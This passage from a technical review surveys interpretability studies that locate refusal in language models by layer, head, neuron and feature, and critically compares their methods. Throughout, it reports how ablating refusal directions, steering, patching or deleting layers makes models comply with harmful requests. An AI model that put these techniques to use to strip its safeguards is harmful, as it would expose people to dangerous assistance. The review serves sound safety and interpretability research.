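The few remaining "refusals" in the first two rows were false alarms, because the keyword search also matched words such as "illegal" in answers that complied.

The three ablations change the same share of responses, but their refusal scores differ. If the scores are log-odds, as in the original method, −3.67 means a probability of about 2% that the answer opens like a refusal, and −0.98 means about 27%. Both are low enough for the model to comply, so counting refusals doesn't reveal the difference. Removing layer 12's direction works better than removing each layer's own direction, even from the other 31 layers.

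The third row shows that stopping the model from refusing doesn't require an intervention at layer 12, but it doesn't show that layer 12 contributes nothing to refusal. Any contribution from layer 12 goes into the residual stream, and the ablation at layer 13 removes most of it if the two layers have similar directions. Measuring layer 12's contribution would require removing that layer's output and leaving the other layers alone. The result is also weak evidence that many layers can each produce refusal independently, because the ablation still covered 31 of the 32 layers.

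Another sweep of the same model, reported in an independent researcher's write-up, *Refusal Structure Across Models*, found that ablation with a vector from layer 9 worked best. The model then complied 80% of the time, compared with 57% for layer 11, 34% for layer 10 and 30% for layer 12. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) places the peak at layer 11. All of these layers have a relative depth between 0.28 and 0.38, so the studies point to the same region, but they differ on the best layer, and their results for layer 12 range from 30% to 97%.

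The choice of token may explain part of this. The July replication took its vector from the marker that closes the user's turn, the same token that Arditi and colleagues selected for Llama 3 8B. A vector from another template token could peak at a different layer. The scores in *Refusal Structure Across Models* also jump between neighbouring layers, from 80% to 34% to 57%, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that builds up smoothly. A difference of one or two layers between such sweeps should not count as a disagreement about how the model works.

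*Refusal Structure Across Models* also compares the directions from different layers. From about layer 15 upwards they are nearly identical, yet removing them has little effect on refusal. The write-up concludes that refusal is determined at around layer 9 and that later layers pass the result on. This is the same pattern as the plateau in the cosine comparison.

### Do readable layers steer?

Many researchers steer at the layer where a probe works best. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether steering also works best there. In one experiment, Billa measured how well the refusal direction separates 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Billa then subtracted the direction at eight of the layers and recorded how much more likely the model became to comply. Across these eight layers, the correlation between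 separation and this increase was 0.945.

This is weaker support for choosing layers with a probe than it appears, because it rests on eight points, four of them in the lowest layers, where steering did almost nothing. Both quantities also rise with depth, which alone would make them correlate. When Billa controlled for depth in the results for factual knowledge, a correlation of 0.78 fell to 0.51. He reports no such check for refusal.

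In layers 0 to 2, the direction classified between 65% and 88% of the prompts correctly, but steering there had no effect or a slightly negative one. Steering at layer 0 left the answers unchanged. Subtracting the direction at layer 13, where it separated the prompts perfectly, removed the refusals.

*Refusal Structure Across Models* reports much less success with Llama 3.2 1B. No single direction raised compliance above 21%, compared with about 90% in Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B. Billa mainly measures the change in the probability of a compliant response, and he prints only a few shortened answers to show that the behaviour changes too. In one, the steered model merely starts to talk about handling explosives safely. His experiment may therefore show where steering changes how an answer opens, but not that the model goes on to comply.

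The gap between reading and steering is much larger for factual knowledge. Billa trained probes on Gemma 2 2B for five tasks, such as completing a sequence of months or naming a capital's country. The probes exceeded 93% accuracy at all 26 layers, but steering had no effect in the early layers. For sequences, steering at the layer with the best probe raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.35 at the best layer for steering.

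The logit lens predicted the effect of steering much better than the probes did. At each layer, Billa measured how often the lens's most likely token was the right answer. This accuracy was zero in layers 0 to 15 and rose steeply from about layer 18. Steering worked in the layers where the accuracy was high. His explanation is that the added vector mostly passes through the remaining layers to the output, so it can raise a word's probability only if it already points towards that word in the model's output space. A trained probe may use any difference between two groups, even one that doesn't affect the next word.

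If the explanation also holds for refusal, the best steering layer would be where the refusal signal has taken a form that leads to words of refusal, which may be well after the model has detected the harm. Excluding the top layers would also matter more, because vectors there are the most likely to point directly at a word.

Other 2026 studies find that the best layers for probing and steering can be close together or far apart. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered a model that handles text, images and sound towards expressing joy. Steering at layer 27, where the probe was best, had an effect of 0.02, about the same as a random vector, while steering at layer 18 had an effect of 0.15. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) ranked the layers of speech recognition models by probe performance and by steering effect. In Whisper, with a vector for the speaker's gender, the correlation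 between the rankings was almost exactly zero, and the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering. In HuBERT, with a vector for the speaker's age, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer was 13 for probing and 12 for steering. Billa's 0.945 therefore can't be assumed to hold for other models or behaviours.

Steering can also fail at a layer that a probe can read because later layers undo the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) added a probe's vector at one layer and tracked the change with probes at later layers. The change was clear at first but disappeared within a few layers. Steering over a range of layers made it last to the output. Steering one layer at a time may therefore underestimate the effect of layers that matter only in combination.

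### Separable late layers in a model that sees images

A vision-language model answers questions about images. A stack of layers called the vision encoder processes the image, and a language model then writes the answer. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) looked for the layers that control refusal in the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. They found that safe and unsafe images formed groups with little overlap at layer 20, then scaled the part of each activation that lies along the line between the two groups. In the table, strength 0 means no change, positive strengths amplify that part, and strengths of −2 or below reverse it.

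| Strength | Layers 7–10: unsafe refused | Layers 7–10: safe refused | Layers 18–20: unsafe refused | Layers 18–20: safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 20% |
| −2 | 82% | 30% | 82% | 26% |
| 0 | 84% | 32% | 84% | 32% |
| 1 | 94% | 60% | 82% | 32% |
| 2 | 70% | 44% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 6% | 8% | 80% | 66% |

Steering at layers 7 to 10 produces refusal rates for unsafe images ranging from 6% to 96%, while steering at layers 18 to 20 hardly changes the rate. Karamat and colleagues conclude that a layer can separate safe from unsafe inputs without controlling refusal. This follows from the results at layers 18 to 20, although steering there at strength 4 does raise refusals of safe images from 32% to 66%.

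It is less clear that the early layers carry a safety signal. The direction points from safe to unsafe images, so amplifying it should increase refusals. It does at strength 1, but at strength 4 refusals nearly vanish, and strongly reversing the direction makes the model refuse almost everything, including safe images. Shrinking all the activations in these layers by 15% has a similar effect, making the model refuse every picture in a collection of ordinary captioned photographs. Large changes at layers 7 to 10 may just damage the model's representation of the image. The published comparison doesn't include a random vector of the same size, which would have tested this. These depths also can't be compared with those in the Llama models, because they belong to a different stack of layers.

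### How hard to push at each layer

To compare layers fairly, a researcher has to steer each one equally strongly, but it isn't obvious how to measure strength. Vu and Nguyen point out that activations grow longer with depth, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A vector of fixed length may therefore be much larger than the activation at layer 5 and negligible at layer 25. Using a vector taken from the layer being steered partly solves this, since these vectors also tend to grow with depth. But most current models rescale the stream before each attention block and MLP, so the effect depends mainly on how far the added vector turns the activation. For this reason, Vu and Nguyen rotate activations by a chosen angle and leave their length unchanged.

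Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, and the strength at which this happens also depends on the layer. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, added a refusal direction to the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B at layers 20, 25, 28 and 31. The text stayed coherent at all four strengths they tried only at layer 20. At layer 31, a strength of 1.5 made every answer incoherent. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 was the best of the four they tested, but only the two lower strengths worked there. A middle layer can therefore seem the best place to steer partly because the output stays coherent under larger changes there, which a behavioural score that ignores coherence would not show.

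### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful in the usual sense, such as requests to reveal their system prompt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that their directions differ but share a large common part. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly.

Khindkar and Povarova asked whether Gemma 2 9B depends on different layers to refuse harmful requests than to refuse questions about its own instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. For each kind of refusal, they switched off the 250 features most associated with it at layers 9, 20 and 31 in turn. A language model rated how fully the answers complied, from 0 to 5.

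For harmful requests, compliance rose by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. For questions about the model itself, it rose by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 at the same layers. Khindkar and Povarova interpret this as two mechanisms, one active from layer 9 and the other only from layer 20.

The first series suggests that features related to harmful requests matter little at a relative depth of 0.21 and much more at 0.48. The second is too uncertain to show how the effect varies with depth. Its value at layer 20 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.55, which covers all three results, and each rating is an average over about 20 prompts. With only three of the 42 layers tested, the change in the first series could have happened anywhere between layers 9 and 20.

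The features change with depth. At layer 9, the features most associated with harmful requests concern things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. At layer 31, they concern apologies and warnings, and switching them off also weakens refusals to discuss the model's own instructions. One would expect this if the late layers mostly put a refusal into words.

Another experiment suggests that the direction affects wording as early as layer 20. Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while the model was answering questions about its system prompt, which it already declined to answer. It still declined, but now said that the information could be used to harm others. Words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1 to 2 when a random vector of the same size was added. This effect would not show up in a steering experiment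 that measured only whether the model refuses.

### A persona that suppresses refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) argue that late layers control whether the model expresses a refusal that earlier layers have already computed. They added a "compliant persona" vector at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tried to restore refusal by either adding the refusal direction at another layer or removing the persona vector. The table gives the share of 313 harmful prompts that each model refused.

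| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| … and refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| … and refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| … and refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| … and persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| … and persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
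| … and persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| … and persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| … and random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Removing the persona vector restores refusal at layers 20 to 22 but not at layer 18, which Zhong and Li regard as their strongest evidence for a gate in the late layers. But two of these results, those at layers 18 and 20, follow from the experiment's design. The vector is added only at layer 20, so removing it at layer 18 can't restore refusal. Removing it at layer 20, immediately after it is added, nearly cancels the intervention, so refusal returns.

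In Llama, removing the persona vector at layer 22, two layers after it was added, restores most refusals, but removing it at layer 24 restores only half. By then, layers 20 to 23 have evidently responded to the vector by changing other parts of the stream, and removing the vector doesn't undo those changes. We don't know whether earlier layers would respond just as well, because Zhong and Li always added the persona at layer 20. The comparison between adding refusal early and late doesn't isolate the effect of depth either, because the early addition came before the persona and the late one after it. Adding the persona at layer 10 and refusal at layer 14 would separate the effect of depth from that of order.

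It is also doubtful that the vector represents a persona distinct from refusal. Zhong and Li obtained it by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to withhold information, deflect and refuse. Its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama, so the two are not simply opposites, but both come from contrasting answering with declining.

A model can also stop refusing without complying. With the persona alone, 42% of Llama's answers counted as harmful. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off topic. With refusal also added at layer 14, Llama Guard rated 98% of the answers unsafe, but a second judge found almost no harmful information in them.

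### When the refusal passes through written reasoning

All the experiments so far treat refusal as something that happens as activations pass up through the layers, before the answer begins. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, in a chain of thought that can run to hundreds of words. This text goes back into the model as input, so a consideration that arose in the upper layers can then reach the lower ones.

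Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, measured how a model's reasoning affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, and steered against refusal at one layer at a time. They first kept the original reasoning and let the model rewrite only the final answer. Steering with a refusal direction measured at the end of the request made at most 39% of the answers compliant, and a direction measured at the end of the reasoning made at most 43% compliant. The other steering tests used only the end-of-request direction. The highest share of compliant answers was 70% when they removed the reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering, which is similar to what the method achieves in ordinary chat models. With steering off, giving the model the reasoning it had written under steering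 made 48% of the answers compliant.

The last result shows that the written reasoning has an effect of its own, since no activation was being steered at that point. The original reasoning seems to have the opposite effect and keep the model refusing. Yang and colleagues infer this from the rise from 39% to 70%, but removing the reasoning might weaken refusal even without steering, and they do not report that condition.

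Steering success also varied by layer in each of these set-ups. For a reasoning model, a layer's measured importance therefore depends on whether the researcher keeps the reasoning fixed or lets the model write it again. A sweep across layers with fixed reasoning tests how well steering at each layer can override text that already argues for refusing, while a sweep with new reasoning also tests how well steering can change that text.

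## Patching and ablating attention heads, neurons and features

Activation patching copies an activation that the model produced on one prompt into its run on another. The researcher doesn't have to choose how strongly to apply it, as they do with a steering vector, which is an average over many prompts. Researchers can also patch or ablate a single attention head, neuron or feature, which may locate safety behaviour more precisely than working with a whole layer.

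### Copying an activation from one prompt to another

Before the work on a single refusal direction, Arditi and Obeso (2023), in *Refusal mechanisms*, looked for the components behind refusal in Llama 2 7B chat. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie", which differ only in the object. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and store its activations.
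2. Run it on a harmless request and measure how strongly it leans towards refusing.
3. Run the harmless request again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one, and let the later layers carry on from there.
4. Measure the leaning again, and repeat for every layer and token.

Their refusal score is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the end of the prompt. A logit is the raw number that the model gives a token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. To compare patches, researchers usually rescale the score:

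recovered fraction = (patched score − harmless score) / (harmful score − harmless score)

A fraction of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it produced the full score of the harmful request. Suppose the bomb request scores 8 and the pie request scores −4, and a patch at some layer raises the pie request's score to 2. The recovered fraction is 6/12, or 0.5, and "Sorry" is now more likely than "Sure". If the two requests had scored 4 and −8, a patch with the same recovered fraction would have raised the pie request's score only to −2, and "Sure" would still be more likely. The recovered fraction is therefore useful for ranking layers, but it doesn't show whether the model refuses.

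Patching the residual stream had a strong effect in three places. At the object word in the lowest layers, the patch replaced "pie" with "bomb". At the last token in the highest layers, it copied a nearly finished output. Patching any behaviour would give these two results. The informative effect was at the opening bracket of the marker that closes the user's turn, in layers 5 to 15 (relative depth 0.16 to 0.47). Patching that token at layer 9 made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, but the model still treated the request as being about a pie. The activation at that token therefore carried the harmfulness of the bomb request but not its topic.

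Attention moves information between tokens, so Arditi and Obeso next patched individual heads at the bracket. Most of the effect came from heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads had noticeably larger effects than the rest. Patching all six made the model offer to help with the pie while warning against illegal ingredients. When they also doubled the heads' contributions, the model refused.

Adewuyi repeated this on Gemma 2 in *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*. The corresponding signal was in layers 8 to 15, and 11 heads passed the same threshold, but patching attention outputs did not fully restore the refusal score. A direction computed from the heads' outputs was enough to make Llama 2 refuse harmless requests, but it had no effect in Gemma 2 2B and had to be scaled up by a factor of more than 26 in Gemma 2 9B. The six-head result in Llama 2 may therefore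 be unusually clear-cut.

### Enough to cause refusal, but not needed for it

In reply to a reader, Arditi and Obeso said they had tried the reverse experiment in two ways. On a harmful request, they replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a harmless request, and separately they ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. The heads are therefore sufficient but not necessary for refusal, so other components must be able to trigger it too.

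*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a small circuit to explain why the two tests can disagree. A neuron in the second layer responds only to "Nobel" and "Peace" together, and a head in the first layer brings it the word "Nobel". Patching working activations into a broken run identifies only the neuron, because neither the head nor the word "Peace" can restore the behaviour alone. Patching broken activations into a working run identifies all three, because the behaviour fails if any one is missing. When parallel routes can each produce the behaviour, patching in working activations identifies all of them, but knocking out one at a time identifies none. The six heads in Llama 2 fit this pattern.

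*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between heads that detect harm and later heads that write along the refusal direction. In five of six models, replacing the detection heads' outputs on a harmful prompt with their outputs on a neutral one closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. The reverse swap closed 39% to 71%. Swapping leaves everything before the detection heads unchanged, so it shows that they influence the refusal heads. But when the researchers removed the harm signal from the detection heads, most of the refusal heads' contribution remained, so much of it must come through other routes.

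*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching only one direction of an activation can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The direction may have two parts. One differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later layers, and the other affects later layers but is normally the same for both prompts. Patching them together changes the output, although neither part alone explains how the model distinguished the prompts. Copying a component's whole output avoids this problem, but it can still affect patches along a refusal direction.

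### A single head in layer 2

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) make the most striking claim for a narrow location in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They ablated one attention head at a time and measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request. For each request, they then ablated the head with the largest effect and had the model answer. The share of harmful answers rose from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 7B chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B.

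This result alone doesn't point to one layer, because the head was chosen separately for each request. To find heads that matter for harmful requests in general, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's top-layer activations over a whole dataset with and without each head. They also ablated each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B chat individually and measured the harmful answers. Most heads made almost no difference, and head 26 in layer 2, at a relative depth of 0.06, mattered most.

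The effect of ablating a head depends heavily on the method. Zhou and colleagues tried two methods. The first makes the head weigh all the tokens so far equally, so the head writes a plain average over them to the residual stream. The second shrinks the head's output almost to zero. Equalising the weights in the top head for the dataset raised the share of harmful answers by 63 percentage points on one set of requests and 58 on another. Shrinking outputs raised it by at most 3 points, even when applied to five heads. The two methods also produced lists of the ten most important heads that hardly overlapped.

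Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety depends on these heads extracting the right information, and that redundancy elsewhere in the model can hide the loss of their output. But if the model still refuses when a head outputs almost nothing, its refusal doesn't depend on that output in the usual sense. The uniform average may damage safety by sending later layers a misleading signal. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) supports this reading, since removing the output of up to 20 high-scoring heads in Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma models undid at most one refusal per model.

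Safety training also seems to contribute little to the head's role in safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, the chat model stayed almost as safe as before.

Some heads suppress refusal. Llama 3.1 8B mostly stops refusing hazardous questions if the prompt tells it to answer with a single letter. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, ablating the heads that promote the answer letters, at around layers 24 to 31, raised the probability of refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Ablating random heads in the same layers changed little. Late heads can therefore affect refusal simply by making other next tokens more likely.

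### Large effects in the lowest layers

Zhao, Li and Sun (2023), in *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models*, also place safety in the early layers. They skip one layer at a time by passing its input straight to the next layer, and measure the layer's causal effect as the average absolute change in the output. On harmful requests, layer 3 had by far the largest effect in Llama 2 13B chat, and layer 1 had the largest in Llama 2 7B chat and Vicuna 13B. They couldn't skip the first layer, so "layer 1" is the model's second.

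Zhao and colleagues interpret these layers as detectors of harm that safety training has overfitted to certain requests, but their sample answers suggest a less specific role. Skipping layer 1 made Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B write a string of identical digits in reply to both harmful requests and a question about the largest planet. Llama 2 13B still refused without layer 3, but its opening changed from "I cannot", with a probability of 0.99, to "Sorry", with a probability of 0.37. Measured by absolute change in output, this is a large effect on safety, even though the model refused both times. Without layer 3, the model also answered the question about the planet by saying what it could not provide. These results suggest that the layer helps the model tell harmless requests from harmful ones, but that refusal doesn't depend on it.

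The same study found that a single entry in the activations of Llama 2 13B, number 2100 in layers 1 and 2, had an effect almost as large as that of a whole layer. On a harmful request, reducing this entry to between 50% and 70% of its value made the refusal more generic, and reducing it further produced gibberish. The entry also had a very large effect on harmless requests. Components that the model needs for any coherent text will rank near the top of a list ordered by effect, whether or not they are related to safety.

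### Patching from a tuned model into its base

All the patches so far copy activations between one model's runs on two prompts, to test which activations carry the difference between a prompt about a bomb and one about a pie. Researchers can also give the same text to a base model and its tuned version, and copy activations from one into the other. This tests which activations carry the difference that training made.

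Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with Llama 3.2 1B and its Instruct version. He took 80 prompts from a dataset by Anthropic in which people had marked one of two answers as better, and measured

margin = log P(better answer) − log P(worse answer)

He then replaced the base model's activations with the tuned model's, one layer at a time. The margin rose most at layer 8 of 16, a relative depth of 0.50, and changed little in the early and late layers. A regression designed to explain the gains with as few layers as possible also kept only layer 8, but its coefficient was negative, so larger differences between the models at that layer were associated with smaller gains.

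This is weak evidence about refusal, because the 80 pairs mix helpfulness with harmlessness and the model never has to decline anything. The small effect in the late layers is also puzzling. Replacing the residual stream at every token after the last layer gives the base model the tuned model's final vectors, so the two margins should become almost the same. If the patches covered every token, the small effect means the two models had similar margins to begin with. The peak at layer 8 would then come from joining the lower half of one model to the upper half of the other, and wouldn't show where training had added anything.

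Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared the neurons of aligned and unaligned models as they generated answers. They then patched the neurons that differed most, and kept them patched throughout the answer. Patching about 5% of all neurons restored 90% of the aligned model's safety. Many of the neurons that mattered for safety also mattered for helpfulness, but the two behaviours needed different activations in them. Even an exact list of neurons may therefore not identify a part of the model that deals only with safety.

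### Features that become active after an ablation

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, ablated the features of sparse autoencoders instead. They found the most effective refusal direction, which came from layer 13 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B. In each layer up to that one, they collected the features most similar to the direction, excluding the lowest layers, where ablation made the text degenerate. They tested these features in blocks of five and kept a block only if ablating it noticeably changed the probability that the answer would begin with "I".

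This left a total of 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma across 861 harmful requests. With these features ablated, Llama gave harmful answers to 70% of the requests and Gemma to 33%, while ablating the same number of random active features had almost no effect. The features spanned a wide range of layers, from 2 to 12 in Llama, where the search could not have found any above layer 13. Many features concerned punctuation or programming, and only a few harm.

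Prakash and colleagues then noticed that 77 of the 110 features in Llama, and 1,656 of those in Gemma, had been inactive on the requests. Leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of requests with harmful answers from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive feature should do nothing. The inactive features had evidently become active once the others were ablated. Prakash and colleagues regard them as a reserve for refusal, a form of self-repair.

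This reserve may not detect harm. In Llama, about three quarters of the inactive features became active after the ablation, nearly all of them at the marker that begins every text. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activations at that marker don't depend on what the user asks. The features must be responding to the ablation itself. They may still affect refusal. In Gemma, raising the corresponding features at the first token made the model call meditation harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it. But the ablation also disrupted Llama's predictions on ordinary text, raising the average error from 2.46 to 3.35, whereas ablating the refusal direction left it at 2.46.

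### Fifty neurons that shape the wording

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, reduce refusal in Qwen3 4B to 50 of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons. They run the model on a harmful request, and again with the dangerous word misspelled so that the model recognises it less well. Each neuron's score is

score = c × Δa

where Δa is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs, and c is how strongly its output weights push towards words of refusal and away from words such as "Sure". The 50 neurons with the largest scores, ignoring sign, are in layers 29 to 35 of 36, at a relative depth of 0.81 to 0.97.

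Liu and colleagues found that ablating these neurons reduced the gap between the logits for refusing and agreeing by 64% on the 16 requests used to find the neurons, and by 57% on 200 new ones. Ablating 50 random neurons in the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%. Patching the neurons' activations from harmful requests into harmless ones recovered 89.5% of the gap and made the model refuse all six harmless requests they tried. By these tests, the neurons are sufficient for refusal and largely necessary, while Arditi and Obeso's heads only half passed the same tests.

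Without these neurons, the model still gave almost no harmful answers. Of 520 answers to harmful requests, 57% changed from a stock refusal to a warning that the act is illegal or unethical, and only three complied, all with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control how the model words a refusal, while the decision to withhold help is made elsewhere. In another test in the same study, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance. They generated only 60 tokens per answer in that test, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that they counted any answer without a formal refusal as compliant.

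The location also follows from how they score neurons, because the factor c measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in layer 12 that triggers refusal by activating neurons in layer 30 has a small c, so it would score low however much refusal depends on it. The method is well suited to finding neurons that directly produce a refusal, but it is likely to miss earlier neurons that act through them.

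The concentration doesn't appear in every model either. The same ablation reduced the gap by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but not at all in Gemma 2 9B.

### Few components, but not always few layers

The table lists what these studies found. Layer numbers follow each study's own count.

| Study | Model | Component | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat | one skipped layer | 1 of 32 | 0.03 |
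| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 13B chat | one skipped layer | 3 of 40 | 0.08 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat | one head | 2 of 32 | 0.06 |
| Arditi and Obeso | Llama 2 7B chat | six heads | 5–10 of 32 | 0.16–0.31 |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 110 features | 2–12 of 32 | 0.06–0.38 |
| Chaudhury | Llama 3.2 1B | one patched layer | 8 of 16 | 0.50 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 50 neurons | 29–35 of 36 | 0.81–0.97 |

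A short list of components can cover many layers. The 110 features in Llama 3.1 are a tiny share of the more than one million available in layers 2 to 12, but those layers make up about a third of the model's depth. Liu and colleagues' neurons are both few and close together. Chen and colleagues' 5% would be about 17,500 neurons in a model the size of Qwen3 4B, 350 times as many as Liu and colleagues needed. But Chen and colleagues need enough neurons to make whole answers safe, while Liu and colleagues need only enough to change how an answer opens.

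Changing a single component may also be enough to break refusal, even if that component is not where refusal happens. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports, from tests on seven models, that intervening on one neuron in one layer is enough. But that neuron gets its input from all the layers below it and acts through those above, so a defence that protected only its layer would leave the other layers involved exposed.

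### How the prompt pair and the score affect the result

Patching can only reveal components that respond to whatever differs between the two prompts. Arditi and Obeso's requests all ask how to make something. A component that recognises requests for instructions would have much the same activation in both runs, so patching it would change little, even if refusal depended on it. Liu and colleagues' pairs differ in spelling, which favours neurons that depend on recognising a dangerous word over those that respond to the intent of a whole request. The prompts also have to line up token by token. Adewuyi couldn't interpret his first results because some of the objects were several tokens long, so he had to choose new ones.

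The words used in the score matter just as much. When Liu and colleagues changed the refusal token, only 30% of the 50 neurons remained on the list. They argue that a different token defines a different circuit. That makes sense for neurons that affect word choice, but a mechanism that controls whether the model helps should not depend on whether the refusal opens with "Sorry" or "I".

The depth a study reports also depends on whether its measure includes indirect effects. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. Measuring each head's direct contribution to the output mainly picks out "amplifier" heads in later layers. Swapping activations between prompts also reveals a "gate" head at an intermediate layer, which contributes little to the output directly but triggers the amplifiers. In all three models, knocking out the gate suppressed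 the contributions of most of the later heads tested. A researcher who used only the direct measure would place refusal in the later layers and could miss the head that triggers it.

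## Removing, scaling and editing whole layers

Defences usually freeze or edit whole layers, so researchers have tested whole layers as well. But one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters contains about 200 million weights, which do far more than produce refusals. An experiment that changes a whole layer therefore has to distinguish damage to refusal from damage to the model's other abilities.

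### Deleting runs of layers

After skipping single layers in Llama 2 and Vicuna, Zhao, Li and Sun worked with two more colleagues on deleting several neighbouring layers at once. In this second study, Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and 13B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Their search has five steps:

1. Delete a run of consecutive layers, so that the layer below the gap feeds straight into the layer above it.
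2. Give the shortened model a harmful request, and have GPT-4 judge whether the answer is harmful.
3. If it is, add one point to every layer in the deleted run.
4. Repeat with other starting layers, other lengths up to about half the model, and other requests.
5. Treat the layers with the most points as critical.

Deleting critical layers made all four models give many more harmful answers to 100 requests from AdvBench. Early layers received nearly all the points. The critical layers were 4 to 6 in Llama 2 7B (relative depth 0.13 to 0.19) and 2 to 6 in Mistral 7B (0.06 to 0.19).

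The points don't show that each of these layers matters, because every layer in a run gets the same credit. Suppose only layer 5 affects refusal, and the model writes nonsense if it loses more than three layers. Six runs of one to three layers include layer 5, so it gets six points. Layers 4 and 6 get three points each, and layers 3 and 7 get one each. The top three are then layers 4, 5 and 6, although layers 4 and 6 don't affect refusal. The researchers also chose how many top-scoring layers to keep, three for Llama 2 7B and five for Mistral.

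It is also unclear how much of each model the search covered. According to the text, the search stops at the first harmful answer, but the printed algorithm has no such stop. The search starts at layer 1 and works upwards, so if it stopped for good at the first harmful answer, it would favour the low layers and often never reach the high ones. If it only stopped lengthening the run of layers from one starting layer, or didn't stop at all, this bias would be small or absent.

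Vicuna and Mistral often answer harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added a system message telling them to be safe. Deleting layers from these two models therefore partly tests whether they can still follow a written instruction, not only whether they refuse because of their training.

Not all the other work on whole layers points to the early ones. Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty (2025), in *SABER*, place safety mechanisms mainly in the middle-to-late layers. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, in *Layer-wise Alignment*, found that skipping certain sets of layers in the image encoders of vision-language models made harmful answers more likely. Those layers process the image before the language model writes anything, so the effect may not involve the layers that produce refusal.

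### Lost refusal or general damage

Deleting layer 4 removes whatever it contributes to refusal, but it also gives layer 5 an input unlike any it received in training. If the model can no longer identify what a request is about, it may stop refusing for that reason alone.

Some of the sample answers suggest that this happened. When asked how to siphon fuel, Llama 2 7B without layers 7 to 11 began by suggesting filling up the tank at a petrol station. The judge counted this answer as harmful, though the model seems to have lost the meaning of "siphon". When asked to design a weapon for an assassination, Vicuna without layers 6 to 9 explained that a silencer suppresses sound, and the judge counted this as harmful too.

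The score can also err in the other direction. With layers 3 to 5 deleted, Llama 2 7B agreed to tell a racist joke and told one. With layer 6 deleted as well, it still agreed but wrote nonsense. Zhao and colleagues count incoherent answers as failures, so the second deletion scored nothing even though it also removed the refusal. A deletion therefore scores only if it stops the refusal and leaves the text coherent enough for the judge to call it harmful.

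Deleting early layers is the most likely to cause general damage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these layers are crucial for understanding the prompt, and they cite research showing that deeper layers generally matter less to a model's overall performance. The deletions that remove refusal are therefore in the part of the model where a deletion would be expected to disrupt everything else too.

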